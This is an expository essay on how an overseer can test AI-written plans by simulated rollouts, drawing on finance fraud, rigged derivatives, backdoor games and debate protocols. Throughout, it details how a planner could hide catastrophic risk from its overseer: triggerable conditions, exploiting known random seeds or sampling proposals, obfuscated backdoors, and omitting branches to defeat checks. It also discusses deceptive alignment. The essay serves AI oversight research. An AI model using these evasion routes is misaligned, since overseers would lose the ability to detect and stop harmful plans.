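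As a result, a track record has to be very long to be convincing. *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) considers an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. If the manager beats the market by 8% every year, the investor needs about 38 years of results to be 95% sure that the manager is skilled. For the hospital, an overseer who began with even odds between p = 0 and p = 0.0001 would need about 29,400 clean rollouts to be 95% sure that p = 0.

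### Why changing the manager's pay doesn't help

The proposed reform of postponing the bonus until the fund closes doesn't remove the incentive to fake returns, because the fake returns compound and the growth in the final bonus offsets the growing chance of a crash. Foster and Young calculate that with $100 million, a 5% bond and a fake excess return of 10% a year, a bonus paid after ten years is worth $43.3 million on average, even though the fund has a 61% chance of crashing first.

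A clawback, which recovers earlier bonuses after a crash, affects the manager in much the same way as postponing the bonuses. Foster and Young (2010) conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that neither measure removes the problem unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

Making managers invest their own money in the fund also does little to help. Selling options at a fair price doesn't reduce the average value of the manager's share, and the manager can often offset the risk to that share with other trades.

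Suppose instead that managers must pay a deposit D, which they lose if the fund crashes. Let X be the product of the excess returns and F the total fee for achieving them. An unskilled manager earns F with probability 1/X and loses D otherwise, so the deposit keeps out a manager who cares only about the average result if

F ≤ D(X − 1).

But D(X − 1) is also the extra amount a skilled manager could make by investing the deposit privately. A deposit large enough to deter the unskilled manager therefore deters the skilled one too.

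Noe and Young conclude that only severe personal penalties would work. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic. In their model, managers who could earn real excess returns may prefer to fake them, and the best way to do so is to take hidden tail risk. They propose long-term contracts that deter this by adjusting when managers are paid based on their cumulative performance.

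Foster and Young compare the industry to a car market where every engine is locked in a black box and anyone can build a car that runs superbly for a while and then breaks down. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so the price of good cars collapses too. Foster and Young ask for transparency because track records alone aren't enough to distinguish skilled managers from the rest.

### How far the comparison applies to plans

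Like Oz's fund, the records plan gains a little nearly every time but risks a rare, large loss. An overseer who sees only rollouts is like an investor who sees only returns. Intent matters little in either case. Foster and Young note that investors fare about the same whether a manager is a con artist or sincerely believes he has a skill he lacks.

The most important difference is that the overseer can read every instruction in the plan before deciding, whereas investors have to ask for transparency. Some dangers may still be hard to recognise. But an overseer who reads the five shortcut plans can see, without any sampling, that the extra 2 units come from leaving out five safeguards.

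The overseer can also produce more evidence by rerunning a simulation with different random draws, and a simulated catastrophe uses only computing time. An investor can't rerun the last decade with different luck, and may lose everything in finding out that a fund can crash.

A manager can use the options market to turn almost any amount of tail risk into extra returns, but a planner can make that exchange only if the task offers a shortcut. A hospital move may not have a shortcut with a catastrophe probability near 0.001, where the most expected loss would go undetected, so the planner may not be able to get close to the 368 units.

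### Conditions that somebody can bring about

The limit of 368 units applies only if the catastrophe is as likely in reality as in the simulator. That assumption is reasonable for a disk failure if the simulator uses the right failure rate, but poor for a condition that the planner, or someone working with it, can make true.

Suppose the hospital's plan contains the instruction "if a support ticket arrives with the number 482917, delete the archive". The simulator gives tickets random six-digit numbers, so the condition holds in one rollout in a million. All 1,000 rollouts will almost certainly miss it, and even an exact calculation of the expected loss under the simulator's random numbers would give only 1 unit. But anyone who knows the number can send that ticket and trigger the deletion, which loses 1,000,000 units.

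If the condition holds with probability s in the simulator and r in reality, and always leads to catastrophe, the probability that the danger passes the test and then does harm is

r(1 − s)^N.

When r and s are equal, this reduces to the earlier expression, whose maximum is 1/(eN). When somebody controls the condition, r can be 1 however small s is. Importance sampling doesn't help then, because it estimates s, not r.

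The planner might make the condition true in a later step of the same plan, for example by writing the file that another step looks for. Another AI system could also make it true, even if nobody arranged for the two to cooperate, as when agents in the AISI test used instructions that an earlier agent had left.

Bishop shows how much a change in conditions can matter even without an opponent. In one example, a program has two branches, and testers run one of them in only 1% of tests. If users run that branch half the time, the bound on the failure rate of any fault in it rises fiftyfold. The average increase for the whole program is 17-fold, because Bishop assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. A planner could deliberately put the danger in the rarely tested branch, so the overseer would have to assume the full fiftyfold increase, which would raise the limit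 from 368 units to about 18,400.

An overseer who can describe such a change has ways to correct for it. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* adjusts the confidence bound for differences between testing and actual operation. This could help if, for example, the hospital knew how often it really took its database offline, but there is no such rate for a person waiting for the right moment to send a ticket.

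The overseer should therefore go through the plan's conditions and ask who could make each one true.

| Condition | Who can bring it about | Probability to use |
|---|---|---|
| A disk fails | Nobody, in normal operation | The measured failure rate |
| The old database is offline for maintenance | Hospital staff | Their schedule, with a margin for changes |
| A certain file exists in a shared folder | The planner, or anything that can write to the folder | 1 |
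| A ticket arrives with a certain number | Anyone who knows the number | 1 |

Setting a condition's probability to 1 means forcing the condition to hold and judging the branch by what follows. The number of rollouts in that branch then limits how much expected loss can go undetected. With ten forced rollouts, a branch that ends in catastrophe 9% of the time could get an expected loss of about 35,000 units past the overseer. With 500, the limit falls to about 740 units. The overseer should therefore concentrate on the harmful branches that somebody could trigger.

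The overseer should ask what a condition would let somebody do that they couldn't do before. This answers the objection that the rule would exclude every plan because staff can bring about nearly any condition in a hospital. A technician with an administrator's password can already delete the archive, so a plan that lets the same technician do so adds little risk. The ticket is dangerous because it lets people delete the archive who couldn't before.

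A condition such as "if the date is after 1 March" comes true without anyone acting, but it may be false in every rollout if the simulator always uses today's date. The overseer can vary the date, but a capable planner might find other signs that a run is simulated.

### Keeping the proposal secret or random

The limit for plain sampling holds even if the planner knows how the overseer samples, as long as it can't predict the random draws. If the overseer reuses its random seeds, a planner that knows them can put a likely catastrophe in a part of the tree that none of those 1,000 rollouts will visit. The overseer should pick new seeds after it receives the plan.

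With importance sampling, the planner can also exploit the proposal distribution. If the overseer samples with every safeguard's failure probability set to 1, a planner could cause a catastrophe only when all four safeguards work, which happens in 66% of real runs. The expected loss would be 656,000 units, and no rollout would show the catastrophe.

We can calculate the limit for any proposal from its largest importance weight, W. If a route to catastrophe has actual probability p and probability q under the proposal, p is at most W × q. The chance that the route stays out of all N rollouts and then does harm is therefore

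p(1 − q)^N ≤ W × q(1 − q)^N ≤ W/(eN).

If the overseer raises each safeguard's failure probability to 0.5, the largest weight is 10.5, and the expected loss that could go undetected rises from 368 to about 3,860 units. The altered probabilities make failed safeguards easier to study but let the planner hide more expected loss in other branches.

An overseer could keep the proposal secret so that the planner doesn't know which branches the rollouts rarely sample. This may help for a while, but a planner that sees which plans the overseer rejects can gradually work out what the proposal tends to find. Training the planner on those verdicts could have the same effect.

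Secrecy is also weaker when the overseer fits the proposal to each plan, as in the cross-entropy method, because the planner then influences the proposal. The planner could include an obvious but minor risk that attracts most of the rollouts, and put the serious danger in another branch.

Random choice among several proposals is more reliable, but how reliable depends on when the overseer chooses. Suppose one proposal reveals a danger in every rollout and another never does. If the overseer picks one at random for the whole batch, the danger goes undetected half the time, however many rollouts there are. If the overseer picks again for each rollout, about 500 of the 1,000 will reveal it. Picking again for each rollout never makes a danger more likely to go undetected than picking once for the batch. If each rollout has probability q of revealing the danger, the chance that N rollouts all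 miss it is (1 − q)^N. This is a convex function of q, so its average over the proposals' values of q, which applies when the overseer picks once, is at least as large as its value at their average, which applies when the overseer picks each time.

With a defensive mixture that is half plain, W is at most 2, so the expected loss that goes undetected is at most about 740 units, even if the planner knows everything except the random draws. The overseer can add secrecy as an extra precaution but doesn't have to depend on it.

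### Penalties on discovery

An overseer who finds a catastrophe can also penalise the planner. Suppose the planner gains G from getting a risky plan approved and loses F if the rollouts reveal the risk. The risk is not worth taking if

F × (chance of discovery) > G × (chance of passing).

For the records plan, these chances are about 9.5% and 90.5%, so the penalty has to be at least 9.5 times the gain, or 19 for the 2 extra units of benefit.

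A larger penalty deters smaller risks. If F is 100 times G, the planner loses on average by taking any risk of catastrophe above about 0.00001, and the expected loss that can go undetected falls from 368 units to just under 10. Getting the same reduction through sampling alone would take about 37 times as many rollouts.

The overseer could also permanently stop using a planner after the first discovery. A planner that always took the records plan's risk would get about 9.5 plans approved on average before the overseer caught it, for a total expected loss of about 950 units. If the catastrophe probabilities of a planner's plans so far add up to P, the chance that it has escaped discovery is at most e^(−NP). The area under that curve is 1/N, so the total expected loss could not exceed 1,000,000/1,000 = 1,000 units, however the planner varied its risks. Without this rule, a planner could add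 up to 368 units of expected loss with every plan.

Foster and Young point out that Oz could avoid such a ban by starting a new fund under another name. Similarly, a ban on a planner would be ineffective if the company replaced it with a copy or with a new version trained in the same way. The ban therefore has to cover every planner likely to share the fault, and the overseer should re-examine those planners' already approved plans.

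Penalties also affect honest planners. If every useful plan carries an unavoidable risk of one in a million, an honest planner will on average lose its place after about 1,000 plans. A very large penalty could make it propose nothing useful, much as a large deposit keeps skilled fund managers out of the market. The overseer can reduce this problem by exempting risks that the planner disclosed in advance, which also gives the planner a reason to disclose them.

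A penalty affects a planner only if the planner knows it is taking a risk or the overseer uses the penalty in training. Training on discovered catastrophes discourages plans whose rollouts show them, but a planner can also avoid the penalty by making the danger depend on a condition the simulator never produces. An overseer who increases the penalty should therefore also check more carefully for conditions that somebody could bring about.

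## Plans whose danger cannot be found by reading them

An overseer that checks a plan's conditions one by one also has to work out what they do together. The whole written plan and a perfectly accurate model of the world would determine the probability of catastrophe, but for some plans nobody knows how to calculate it from them in a reasonable time. A planner that knows more than the overseer might be able to write such a plan on purpose.

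### Counting the ways to lose the records

The records plan is easy to assess because its safeguards fail independently, so the overseer can multiply four numbers. Safeguards that share causes are harder. Suppose that on the night of the move the power may dip, the network may drop and the load may spike, each with probability 0.5, and that:

- the backup fails if the power dips or the network drops;
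- the comparison fails if the network drops or the load spikes;
- the switch fails if the load spikes or the power dips.

The hospital loses its records if all three safeguards fail, which has a probability of 0.5. Listing the eight combinations of events shows that this happens in the four where at least two of the events occur. Each safeguard fails three-quarters of the time, but multiplying those probabilities gives 0.42, which is too low because the failures are not independent.

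A plan with 100 such events and a few hundred safeguards would fit on a few pages, but it has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. Shortcuts exist for many plans, but nobody knows one that works for all of them. This counting problem belongs to #P ("sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting solutions when any single solution is quick to check. It is #P-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

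The same difficulty arises for plans in general. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) considers plans that are a fixed sequence of steps in a world with a compact description. Evaluating such a plan is complete for PP, the yes-or-no counterpart of #P, which asks whether a probability exceeds a threshold. Evaluation is hard because the description is compact. If the overseer could list every possible state of the world, it could work through them one at a time, but 100 yes-or-no facts already describe 2¹⁰⁰ states.

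Sampling avoids this problem when a rough answer is enough. A thousand plain rollouts estimate any plan's probability of catastrophe to within about 0.03, however complicated the plan is. But the records plan breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 0.00001, and to estimate probabilities that small, the overseer needs to know which combinations of events cause catastrophes. If some safeguards fail only when an event does *not* happen, finding even one such combination can be NP-complete, which means as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method will find a good proposal distribution for every such plan.

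These results describe the hardest cases. The solvers used in symbolic execution solve many large problems that are hard in theory, and an honest planner has no reason to write a plan they can't analyze.

### Choosing well against chance

Some plans leave decisions to whoever carries them out. Suppose a technician decides whether to make the move tonight or tomorrow, then learns whether the link to the regional index is up. The probability that it is up is 0.5. The technician then either continues or goes back to the old system. The table shows the chance that staff have no access to records the next morning.

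| Night | Link | If the technician continues | If the technician goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | up | 10% | 20% |
| Tonight | down | 60% | 20% |
| Tomorrow | up | 5% | 40% |
| Tomorrow | down | 30% | 40% |

To find the best choice, the overseer works backwards, taking the better option at each decision and the average at each chance node. Moving the records tonight gives 10% or 20%, which averages 15%. Moving them tomorrow gives 5% or 30%, which averages 17.5%, so the technician should move them tonight. But if the technician had to settle both decisions in advance, the best plan would be to choose tomorrow and continue, because the best possible result for tonight would then be 20%. The value of the first decision therefore depends on how well later decisions can respond to chance.

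With 50 rounds, each a two-way decision followed by a two-way chance event, the tree again has 2¹⁰⁰ end points. Christos Papadimitriou called problems like this games against nature and showed in 1985 that they are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Working backwards needs little memory because the computer can explore one path at a time and keep only the running totals along it, but it may have to explore every path. For some of these games, even finding a close approximation is PSPACE-hard.

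The overseer faces such a problem when a plan includes the instruction "do whatever is safest at that point", or when the overseer wants to know whether a safer plan exists. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows how the difficulty of finding a good plan depends on which plans are allowed.

| Question about a compactly described world | Complete for |
|---|---|
| Does this fixed sequence of steps succeed often enough? | PP |
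| Does any short plan without loops? | NP^PP |
| Does any short plan, with or without loops? | PSPACE |
| Does any plan of any length? | EXP |

Each class contains the one above it. NP^PP describes guessing a plan and then solving a counting problem to check it. EXP is the only class for which anyone has proved that the worst cases take exponential time. For the others, this is widely conjectured.

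### A seller who knows which loans are bad

A hard problem is useful for hiding danger only if the planner knows the answer and the overseer can't find it. For example, anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors takes longer, and with numbers of a thousand digits no known computer could recover them. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical contract that pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor of some very long number. Only the seller who made up the number can estimate what the contract is worth.

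A buyer would refuse such a strange contract. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in products like those banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans and sells claims on the payments. The safest claims lose money only if an unusually large number of the loans default.

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 classes of loan, such as mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores, and 100 loans in each class. It makes 1,000 products, each pooling 100 loans from different classes. An ordinary loan defaults with probability 0.5, and a product pays in full unless more than 65 of its loans default. If all the loans were ordinary, about one product in 1,000 would fail to pay in full.

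Now suppose 40 of the classes are "lemons", whose loans always default. The bank knows which classes these are, while buyers know only roughly how many there are. If the bank assigns loans to products at random, each product gets about four lemon loans, and about three of the 1,000 products fail. But the bank could put all the lemon loans in the same 100 products, 40 in each. Each of those products would fail with probability 0.88, so nearly 90 would fail instead of three.

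In principle, a buyer can detect this without knowing which classes are lemons, by checking whether any set of 40 classes appears too often in some group of products. There are more than 10⁷¹ such sets. At this small scale, the buyer can more quickly compare products in pairs, since two honest products share about 10 classes and two rigged ones share about 44. To avoid this, the bank needs a much larger market and a less obvious concentration of lemons. The number of defaults in a pool of D loans varies by roughly √D, so on the order of √D extra lemons are enough to make a product likely to fail.

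Arora and colleagues represent the market as a graph. Each class and each product is a point, and a line joins a product to a class if the product includes a loan from that class. The rigged products and the lemon classes form a dense subgraph, a group of points with more lines between them than chance would produce. The planted dense subgraph problem is to tell a random graph from one with such a group planted in it. Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain sizes of graph and group, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If they are right, buyers with limited computing power can lose more than the lemons were worth.

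An honest bank loses too, because buyers who can't rule out rigging will pay as if it had happened. The bank has no known way to prove otherwise, since nobody knows a short proof that a graph has no dense group. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that needs cash and has a typical number of lemons. The losses below depend on their example values and are percentages of what the loans would be worth with no lemons.

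| How the bank sells | Bank's loss |
|---|---|
| One product pooling all the loans | 1.0% |
| Many products, buyers with unlimited computing power | 2.3% |
| The loans themselves, without pooling | 6.2% |
| Many products, buyers with limited computing power | 8.5% |
| No sale | 9.0% |

If buyers can't check the products, pooling leaves the bank worse off than selling the loans directly, and hardly better off than selling nothing.

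### Objections to the derivatives result

The conclusion depends on the hardness assumption, which is stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Under that conjecture, some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method that works in every case. The assumption here also requires the problem to be hard for typical random graphs. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with a short version of the work, calls the assumption plausible but less standard and says it could be false. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009), which invited readers to find planted groups, also notes that a clever algorithm could disprove it at any time.

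In the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the result, Keith Irwin objected that a problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable for the sizes that occur in real markets. He also suggested that buyers might manage with an approximate price. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, acknowledged that they had not studied real derivatives in depth, but replied that the assumption concerns the kind of graph that arises in their model, and that real markets are more complicated and so probably harder to analyse. His reply addresses the worry about unrepresentative worst cases better than the one about size.

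Barak also pointed out that in practice people value these products with Monte Carlo simulations rather than the best detection algorithms, and that these simulations would miss a planted group. An overseer who relies on plain rollouts would have the same weakness.

Another commenter proposed letting the buyer choose which loans go together, or having both sides agree on a random draw. Either method stops the seller from concentrating the lemons, which avoids the problem without challenging the mathematics.

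The comparison with planning is closest when a planner makes many similar choices and knows something that the overseer doesn't. Suppose a hospital group is moving records at 1,000 sites in batches, and each batch has spare capacity to repair a few faulty archives. A planner that knew which archives were faulty could put enough of them in the same batches to exceed that capacity. The overseer could read the whole schedule and know the true failure rates without noticing anything wrong. A plan for a single hospital with four safeguards is far too small to hide a danger this way.

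### A game of hidden triggers

A planner could also hide the danger in one step's response to a rare condition. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this at ARC as a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a program that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. In the game, a program takes a list of yes-or-no facts and answers 0 or 1. The attacker knows the defender's method, and both know which class of programs the attacker may use. The game proceeds as follows:

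1. The attacker picks a clean program f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second program from the class, f*, that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. It can read the whole program and run it on other inputs, and it has to say which pair it received.

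The attacker has to commit to f before the draw. Otherwise, if the class contained the plans that delete the archive for exactly one ticket number, an attacker who knew the trigger could choose a clean plan that deletes it on the trigger and a modified plan that deletes it on some other random number. Whichever plan the defender was given, it would see one random deletion number and a ticket that doesn't match it, so it could only guess.

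### When a defender with unlimited time can win

If the defender has unlimited computing time, its chance of winning depends almost entirely on ε and the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which programs in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "restore if the backup is more than h hours old" have a VC dimension of 1, because some rules restore a given backup and others don't, but no rule restores the newer of two backups without also restoring the older. A table in which the programmer can set 1,000 answers freely has a VC dimension of 1,000.

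For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender loses at most 15dε of the time, and that every defender can be made to lose about (d − 1)ε/2 of the time, capped at the 50% loss rate of guessing. When d is 100, the defender can keep its losses to 0.15% if ε is one in a million, but can hardly do better than guess if ε is one in a hundred.

The defender wins by learning what the program ought to answer. It runs the program on random inputs, uses the results to predict the program's answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. If ε is one in a million, the defender can use about 200,000 random inputs and still have at least an 80% chance of avoiding every altered one. It repeats this with fresh inputs, and if most of the predictions disagree with the program's answer, it concludes that it has received the trigger. This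 works because, in a class with a low VC dimension, most programs that agree with this one elsewhere don't share its rare exception.

### Learning, obfuscation and small trees

The general prediction method takes exponential time, but some classes have faster ones. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to produce, with high probability, a program that is right on nearly all inputs. The defender can use such an algorithm to make its predictions, so it can defend every efficiently PAC learnable class in polynomial time.

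It can't do this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. These circuits are networks of simple logic gates that can represent almost any practical computation on inputs of a fixed size. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An obfuscator of this kind rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that nobody with feasible computing power can tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size it started from. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one in 2021 whose security rests on well-studied assumptions.

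In outline, the attacker uses a circuit whose answers look random, so other inputs give the defender no clue about the right answer on the trigger. Obfuscation hides the part of the circuit that makes the exception. No polynomial-time defender can then do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is small compared with the number of possible inputs. The circuit's full description contains enough information to expose the trigger, but extracting that information would take too long.

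Small decision trees are much easier for the defender. A decision tree asks one yes-or-no question at a time until it reaches an answer at a leaf. If every combination of facts is equally likely, a leaf k questions deep receives a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs, so deeper leaves are reached less often. The defender can therefore count the questions the tree asked about the current input and raise an alarm if there were too many, without running the tree on any other input.

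Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender raises an alarm whenever an input takes 17 or more questions to reach a leaf. A random input goes that deep less than 1% of the time, so false alarms are rare. Suppose also that the clean and altered trees disagree on fewer than one input in ten billion. They disagree on every input that reaches the trigger's leaf in both trees. For those inputs to be that rare, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 34. Because the trigger is random, its leaf in the clean tree is almost always at most 16 deep. Its leaf in the altered tree is then at least 18 deep, so the defender catches it.

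Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the program reached its answer. A similar check on logic formulas might look for gates that receive an unusual pattern of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula that has an exception on just one input, even though every gate receives every pattern at least an eighth of the time. The check would miss this exception unless the defender rewrote the formula first.

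### Where a planner and an overseer differ from the game

A plan with a rare dangerous branch resembles f*, since both behave normally in almost every run. But several of the game's assumptions don't fit such plans well.

| In the game | With a planner and an overseer |
|---|---|
| The defender can read the whole program | True of a written plan, but often not of the AI systems it calls on |
| The defender judges one input when it arrives | True of a monitor that can halt the plan, but not of approval in advance |
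| The trigger is random | False if the planner chooses the condition |
| There is a clean program | Usually false, because the planner writes only one plan |
| Every change counts as a backdoor | The overseer cares only about harmful ones |

Approval in advance is harder because the overseer has no particular input to examine. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can use digital signatures to give a model a backdoor that no feasible test can detect without the trigger. An overseer who can't rule out such a branch could still monitor the plan as it runs, but this only helps if the overseer can stop the plan before the damage is done.

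A planner that chooses the condition can also defeat the depth check by omitting a safe branch. Suppose a safe plan would need 34 questions to recognise a rare emergency, and would then restore the backup. If the planner omits that branch, the plan follows a short, common path in the emergency and keeps copying, so the check detects nothing unusual. A random trigger would almost never fall on that emergency, but a planner could choose it deliberately.

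False alarms matter more in a hospital than in the game, where the defender loses one round for each. The check counts every rare path as suspicious, including those that handle real emergencies, and stopping a restore halfway through could lose the hospital's records.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects that it is in training. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying in that case, because nobody plants the trigger and a similar learning process would have produced the fault. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but a trained network can still be hard to read in a looser sense. The developer, however, has the full training record. In the circuit example, a defender who had the secret key used to build the circuit could easily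 find the trigger. An overseer might similarly learn more from a record of how the planner arrived at its plan than from the plan alone.

### Accepting only plans in a checkable form

Each of these hardness results shows that some plans in a class are hard to check, but the overseer doesn't have to accept every plan in the class. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) uses this freedom to solve the problem of the rigged loans. Testing whether an arbitrary graph has a dense group may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct graphs that provably have none. A regulator could require the seller to use one of these graphs, and the buyer would only have to check that the seller had done so.

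The graphs are expanders, in which any small set of assets is spread over nearly as many products as possible. Suppose each asset appears in 20 products, and every small set of assets appears in at least 95% as many products as it would if no two of its assets shared one. Ten lemons then appear in at least 190 different products, at least 180 of which contain exactly one lemon. The seller can still choose which assets share products with the lemons, but it gains little from this. Zuckerman's bound on that gain is a tenth of the simplest bound for an unrestricted arrangement.

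He prefers a fixed graph to a random-looking one because a seller who had to generate the arrangement from the current time, for example, could try different times and keep the most profitable arrangement. The hospital group could likewise fix in advance which sites go in which batches.

For a single plan, the overseer could require a tree with at most 1,000 paths and a known probability at each chance node. It could then calculate the probability of every path exactly and use its 1,000 rollouts to run each path once. The rival plan would meet this requirement because its nine safeguards have 512 combinations. A plan that responded separately to every combination of 100 conditions would have too many paths, but one that stopped and called a technician at the first problem would have only 101.

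Under that restriction, if each of the 100 conditions has a 1% chance of occurring, 63% of runs will stop and wait for a technician, including many in which the planner could have solved the problem itself.

A less restrictive form divides the plan into stages and limits what each stage can pass on to the next. If each stage can pass on only ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible states between stages. A computer could calculate the probability of catastrophe over 100 stages in about 100 million steps, which takes seconds. But the plan couldn't record which of 40 wards had moved, since that would take 2⁴⁰ states. It could record how many had moved, which takes only 41 states, but it couldn't go back to the ward where something had gone wrong.

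The overseer has to weigh this lost usefulness against the danger that might be hidden in a less restricted plan. If the restrictions reduced the benefit of a typical plan from 8 units to 6, they would be worthwhile if they lowered the average probability of catastrophe by more than 2 in a million. They might not be worthwhile for a plan whose worst case is less serious. The same trade-off arises in finance, where *Complex Financial Products* discusses whether regulators should ban products that nobody can verify.

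A planner can also technically satisfy the rules by moving the complexity out of the plan. "Run the supplier's migration tool" is a single readable step, but the tool may contain millions of lines of code. Forbidding such steps would rule out most useful plans. The overseer can instead assume that the tool does the worst thing its permissions allow, and limit those permissions. For example, if the tool can write only to a copy of the records, even its worst behaviour leaves the originals intact.

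Some valuable plans will still not fit any form the overseer can check in full. In many of these plans, a dangerous path is hard to find but easy to confirm, because the overseer can follow it from start to end once somebody points it out.

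## Using a second model to point out the danger

An overseer can have another AI model, called a critic, search for a dangerous path, and then check whatever it reports. Suppose a critic reports that the hospital loses its records if the backup, the comparison, the switch and the technician all fail. The overseer can test the backup, then test each later safeguard in runs where it has forced the earlier ones to fail, instead of waiting for an event with a probability of 0.0001. Each test measures a failure probability of about 0.1. As in splitting, the product of the four probabilities is the path's probability, even if the safeguards depend on one another. With 250 tests of each safeguard, the overseer has enough evidence to reject the plan, just as it did when it tested the safeguards separately.

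The overseer doesn't need to trust the critic, because a false report would fail these tests. It also doesn't need to know about other paths, since they could only raise the total probability of catastrophe. Showing that this probability is *at most* some value is much harder, because it requires accounting for every path.

### Proving that a risk is large

A critic may know of thousands of dangerous paths, each too unlikely to matter alone. In 1986 Goldwasser and Sipser published a way to check that a set is large without going through its members. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (2013) describes their method as a form of sampling, in which a random hash function picks out a few members.

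Suppose the hospital's simulator derives all its chance outcomes from 30 random bits, so there are about 1.07 billion equally likely runs. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.0001, about 107,000 of them end in catastrophe. The check works as follows:

1. The overseer picks a random hash function, which scatters the runs over about 215,000 bins, and picks one bin at random.
2. The critic names a catastrophic run in that bin, if it can find one.
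3. The overseer replays the run to confirm that it ends in catastrophe.
4. They repeat this with new hash functions and bins, and the overseer counts the successes.

With 107,000 catastrophic runs, a random bin has at least a 37.5% chance of containing one. With half as many, the chance is at most 25%. After 400 bins, the overseer would mistake one case for the other less than 1% of the time, having replayed at most 400 runs. The critic searches about 5,000 runs per bin, or two million in total, so it does the work that the overseer would have to do under plain sampling. A critic that doesn't search thoroughly can make the risk look smaller than it is, but no critic can name catastrophic runs that don't exist. *Primes via Zeros* (2025) states the general result, that a set can be distinguished from one at most half as large whenever membership is easy to verify.

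### Why a small risk is harder to prove

The critic's failures to find a catastrophic run don't prove that such runs are rare, because it can always claim to have found none. Fortnow's 1987 protocol for proving that a set is small avoids this problem by giving the verifier a random member of the set that the prover doesn't know. Here, the overseer would hold a secret catastrophic run, tell the critic which bin it falls in, and ask the critic to name it. The critic can often get it right if catastrophic runs are scarce, because the bin will contain few others, but can only guess if they are plentiful.

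The hospital's overseer has no such run. Finding one by plain sampling would take an average of 10,000 rollouts for the records plan and a billion for the rival, and an overseer who could run that many would have little need for the protocol.

Plans written as an explicit formula are an exception. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) recounts how Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that a single prover can prove exact counts. The prover claims a total, then supplies a polynomial describing how the total depends on the first yes-or-no event. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total. The verifier replaces the event with a random number and repeats the check for the next event, until it can evaluate the formula itself. A prover who claims a false total must supply a false polynomial at some step, and two different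 polynomials of low degree agree at so few points that a random number nearly always exposes the false one.

The prover still has to solve the counting problem, which may be infeasible. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) also point out that such general results fail when part of the computation is a black box, such as a human judgement or a reading from a real system. They propose making two models compete instead.

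### A debate about random events

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version for computations with random steps. Model A claims that the computation answers "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and model B disputes this. At each random step:

1. A states the probability that this step comes out "yes", given what has happened so far.
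2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no more than the stated probability, the step comes out "yes".
4. B accepts the step or challenges it.

If B challenges a step, the judge samples that step many times, with the earlier outcomes held fixed. A loses if the observed frequency is too far from the stated probability, and otherwise B loses. If B never challenges, the last step determines the verdict.

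Suppose A states that the backup fails with probability 0.1, and the two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.43. They add up to 1.05, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.05. This is below 0.1, so the backup fails in this run. If either model draws its number uniformly and independently, the result is uniform whatever the other does, so the other model can't bias it. If A instead stated a probability of 0.3 to make the plan look worse, B could challenge that figure and the judge would test the backup.

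Competition lets the overseer gather evidence for either answer. An honest A can win by stating correct probabilities if the computation usually answers "yes", and an honest B can win by challenging A's inflated probabilities if it rarely does. The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 3/5 of the time against any opponent, and repeating the debate makes the majority verdict more reliable.

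### Does debate beat plain sampling?

The cost depends on how sensitive the answer is to errors in the step probabilities. The sensitivity constant K satisfies

(change in the probability of "yes") < K × (largest change in any step's probability)

for every alternative set of step probabilities, including ones far from the truth. The judge needs on the order of K² samples. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time on the order of K²T log T.

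A single run of the records plan ends in catastrophe far too rarely for a protocol that separates probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the debate has to be about whether a large batch of runs contains a catastrophe. The probability that it does is 63% for 10,000 runs, just short of 2/3, and 67% for 11,000.

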